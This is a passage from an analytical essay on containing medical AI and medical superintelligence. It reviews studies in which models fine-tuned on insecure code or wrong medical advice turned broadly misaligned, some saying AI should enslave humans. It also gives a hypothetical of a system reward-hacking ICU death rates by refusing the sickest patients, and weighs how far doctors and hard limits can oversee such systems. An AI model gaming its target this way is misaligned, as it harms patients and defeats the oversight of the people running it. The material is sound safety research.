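Developers build medical AI on general models because those models perform well. If scaling general models is the best route to superhuman medical skill, as its supporters believe, then the first healthcare superintelligence will probably be a general system used for medicine rather than a narrow medical one.

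Restricting a model's permissions is still worthwhile. A model that can read one patient's record and suggest a prescription for a doctor to sign can do far less damage than the same model with access to the internet and the hospital's whole network. This is containment in Suleyman's sense, and it works to some extent no matter how capable the model is.

But a system needs many permissions to manage patients well. MIRA could already prescribe drugs and admit patients in its simulated hospital. Even a system that can only send messages affects what patients and doctors do. Permissions are also easy to change, since a company can give its general model access to something outside medicine in an afternoon, whereas a model without the ability would need new training. Suleyman acknowledges the pressure to loosen such limits, describing a collective action problem in which developers of less safe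 systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely.

### Why medical knowledge also serves misuse

Medicine itself requires some dangerous abilities. Vaccine developers need to know how a pathogen infects people, spreads and escapes the immune system, and the same knowledge would help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but could also help someone find them. Ueda and colleagues mention this only briefly, warning that a malicious insider could repurpose a healthcare superintelligence for harm.

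Limiting a system to medicine removes some routes to misuse, such as breaking into computers, but leaves biology, where a mistake or an attack could affect the most people. The risk also depends on which parts of medicine the system covers. A system that only diagnoses skin conditions offers little to an attacker, but one that meets Reis-Filho and Chang's definition must be able to discover new biology, which an attacker could misuse.

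### Emergent misalignment

Medical training may also affect a model's behaviour outside medicine. In 2025 researchers found that training a model to do one narrow task badly can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

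Training on bad medical advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, along with correct and incorrect answers. In every field, training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. However, about 10 of the 44 test questions were about health, so some of the medical version's bad answers were on the subject it was trained on.

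In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice from another 2025 study, then asked it 168 non-medical questions, eight times each. A second AI model judged 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) to be misaligned but coherent. A version trained on harmless medical advice gave no misaligned answers in 112 attempts, but it was asked different questions.

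A few hundred examples of bad advice may be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced roughly the same rate.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers | Study |
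|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful medical advice | 26.8% | Haseeb and Tahir |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Risky financial advice | 34.5% | Haseeb and Tahir |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dangerous sports advice | 27.3% | Haseeb and Tahir |
| OLMo 3 7B | Wrong career advice | About 45% | Paulo and colleagues |

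The studies used different questions and judges, so only rates from the same study are comparable. Betley and colleagues note that misalignment is generally more common in larger and more capable models, so a superintelligence built this way may be more prone to it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters a model learns to imitate from its original training text, some of which are malicious. When a model is then trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to lower the loss, because such a character would give that advice. But the character also behaves badly on other subjects. In GPT-4o, the team found a pattern of internal activity that it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Betley's team found supporting evidence when it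 kept the insecure code in its training data the same but changed the requests so that users asked for it on purpose, for example for a class. The broad misalignment did not appear.

When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of correct and subtly incorrect health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. A carefully chosen medical dataset would probably contain far fewer errors. Misalignment was also easy to reverse in a model trained on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

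Preventing emergent misalignment is harder. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to prevent it during training, and each had drawbacks. One method penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but made some harmless new tasks harder to learn. The best method added safe examples to the training data that were much harder for a misaligned model to predict than for an aligned one.

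It is unclear how much real harm a model like this would do. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict harm in practice, and the tests recorded answers to odd questions, not actions in a hospital. But the experiments are strong evidence that a developer who changes a general model's medical behaviour also has to test its behaviour outside medicine.

### Ordinary medical training

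Training on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Training on clinical questions, for example, rewards a model for answering, which can weaken its earlier training on when not to answer.

Some models have scored worse on safety tests after extra medical training. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe answers to high-risk medical questions. UltraMedical, a version with extra medical training, scored 61.2, but another medical version scored only 4.8. On the Japanese test *JMedEthicBench* (2026), where higher scores are safer, Qwen3-32B fell from 6.40 to 4.85 after medical training, and a smaller Qwen model fell from 5.60 to 4.50.

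The effect of medical specialisation on safety depends on how developers train the model and how researchers measure safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than the general models they came from, while UltraMedical was safer. Medical training can evidently preserve safety if developers design it to, but specialisation alone does not make a model safer.

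### The wrong goal inside the hospital

A system limited to medicine can still do serious harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Ueda and colleagues imagine a hospital that instructs a superintelligence to reduce deaths in its intensive care unit. The system could do this by refusing to admit the sickest patients. AI researchers call this reward hacking, because the system raises its score in a way its makers did not intend.

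A hypothetical example shows how successful this could look. Suppose doctors refer 100 patients to the unit. Of these, 80 are moderately ill, and 10% of them would die with intensive care and 20% without it. The other 20 are critically ill, and 60% of them would die with intensive care and 90% without it.

| Policy | Deaths in the unit | Death rate in the unit | Deaths among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
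| Admit everyone | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Refuse the critically ill | 8 | 10% | 26 |

The unit's death rate halves, but six more people die. The hospital could fix this by counting deaths among everyone referred to the unit, but the system might then lower the death rate by discouraging doctors from referring patients who are likely to die.

A more intelligent system might understand what the hospital meant and still pursue the score, because a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Ueda and colleagues think that greater creativity and planning ability make a system more likely to find such loopholes. They also describe a system that aims only to prolong life and pushes a dying patient towards intensive treatment that causes suffering.

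Something similar has already happened with a much simpler program. An algorithm widely used in American health care chose which patients would get extra help with complex illnesses. It used the amount spent on a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, the algorithm underestimated their needs and was less likely to refer them for help. Replacing cost with direct measures of illness greatly reduced the bias.

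That algorithm was about as narrow as medical software can be, and it had no autonomy, so neither kind of limit would have prevented the error. Its simplicity made the cause easier to find, because researchers could see what went into it. Ueda and colleagues expect bias in a superintelligence to be much harder to trace. Image-reading models can already predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which experts cannot do, and nobody knows how the models do it. Deleting race from the records would not stop such a model from using it.

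### Whether doctors can supervise a better system

Suleyman's proposal keeps people in charge, and in a hospital those people would mostly be doctors. To supervise a system that outperforms them, doctors would have to notice its rare mistakes without rejecting too much of its good advice.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 10 of them dangerous. A doctor reviewing them catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The doctor stops 8 dangerous recommendations and about 500 sound ones, so more than 98% of the rejections are mistakes. After enough of these mistakes, most doctors would start approving nearly everything. Ueda and colleagues fear that human supervisors could become "rubber stamps", legally accountable for decisions they do not really understand. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes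 this danger as automation bias, in which doctors defer to a program even when their own judgement is more accurate.

Supervision also requires doctors to keep their skills while the system does more of the work. The main evidence that they may lose them is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the live video. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without the software, before and after its introduction. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

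The Polish study was not randomised, so changes in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the Polish study's.

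| Endoscopists | Detection without AI, before using it | Detection without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of detection afterwards were 0.93 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with no loss or a moderate one. The Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two intervals overlap slightly. Loss of skill is plausible, but these two small studies do not settle whether it happens. Both tested software that only points things out on a screen, and doctors might lose more skill if a system did all of their reasoning.

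Some forms of supervision do not require the supervisor to be better than the system. Software can refuse any dose above a maximum, however clever the argument for it. Ueda and colleagues also suggest off switches, hospital committees with the authority to pause a system, and weaker AI systems that each check part of its reasoning. Hard limits like these are the best support for Suleyman's claim, since a hospital can enforce them on a system it doesn't fully understand. But people can write such rules only for harms they can describe in advance, and it is harder to program a rule against neglecting a patient to improve the figures than one that caps a dose at 1,000 mg.

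Hospitals can also monitor patient outcomes, but when deaths are rare, a small rise in the death rate is as hard to detect as a small improvement in a trial.

### Systems that cannot leave their domain

The strongest reply for Suleyman is that some AI systems are limited in what they can do as well as what they are allowed to do. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures, and it cannot hold a conversation, write software or make a plan. No instruction could turn it into a general agent. Anyone who worries mainly about losing control of AI has good reason to prefer such systems, which have already produced superhuman results.

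They achieve this by doing only a small part of medicine. AlphaFold can't take a history, read a doctor's notes, weigh a patient's wishes or decide which protein is worth studying. Each new task needs its own data and its own way of checking answers, and few parts of medicine have a dataset like the Protein Data Bank. A hospital with a hundred such programs would still need people to choose among them and combine their results.

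Models trained only on coded medical events from patient records, such as Delphi-2M and Epic's models, are a promising middle case. They can forecast a wide range of diseases but cannot write an email or a computer program, which shows that a system can cover much of medicine without general ability. However, their training data include only what hospitals record, they are far better at forecasting than at choosing treatments, and they could not explain a decision to a patient. None comes close to meeting any published definition of medical superintelligence.

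Narrow systems can also cause harm. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of need was narrow, and so are DNA-trained models that can generate viral genomes. Limiting a system's abilities to one field protects people from its acting on its own outside that field, but not from a bad goal or a malicious user within it.

Developers can make up for what narrow models lack by having a general model operate them, as Claude or GPT might call AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure. The combined system could plan, talk to patients and use superhuman tools. It would also have every ability of the general model, so keeping it to medicine would again depend on permissions.
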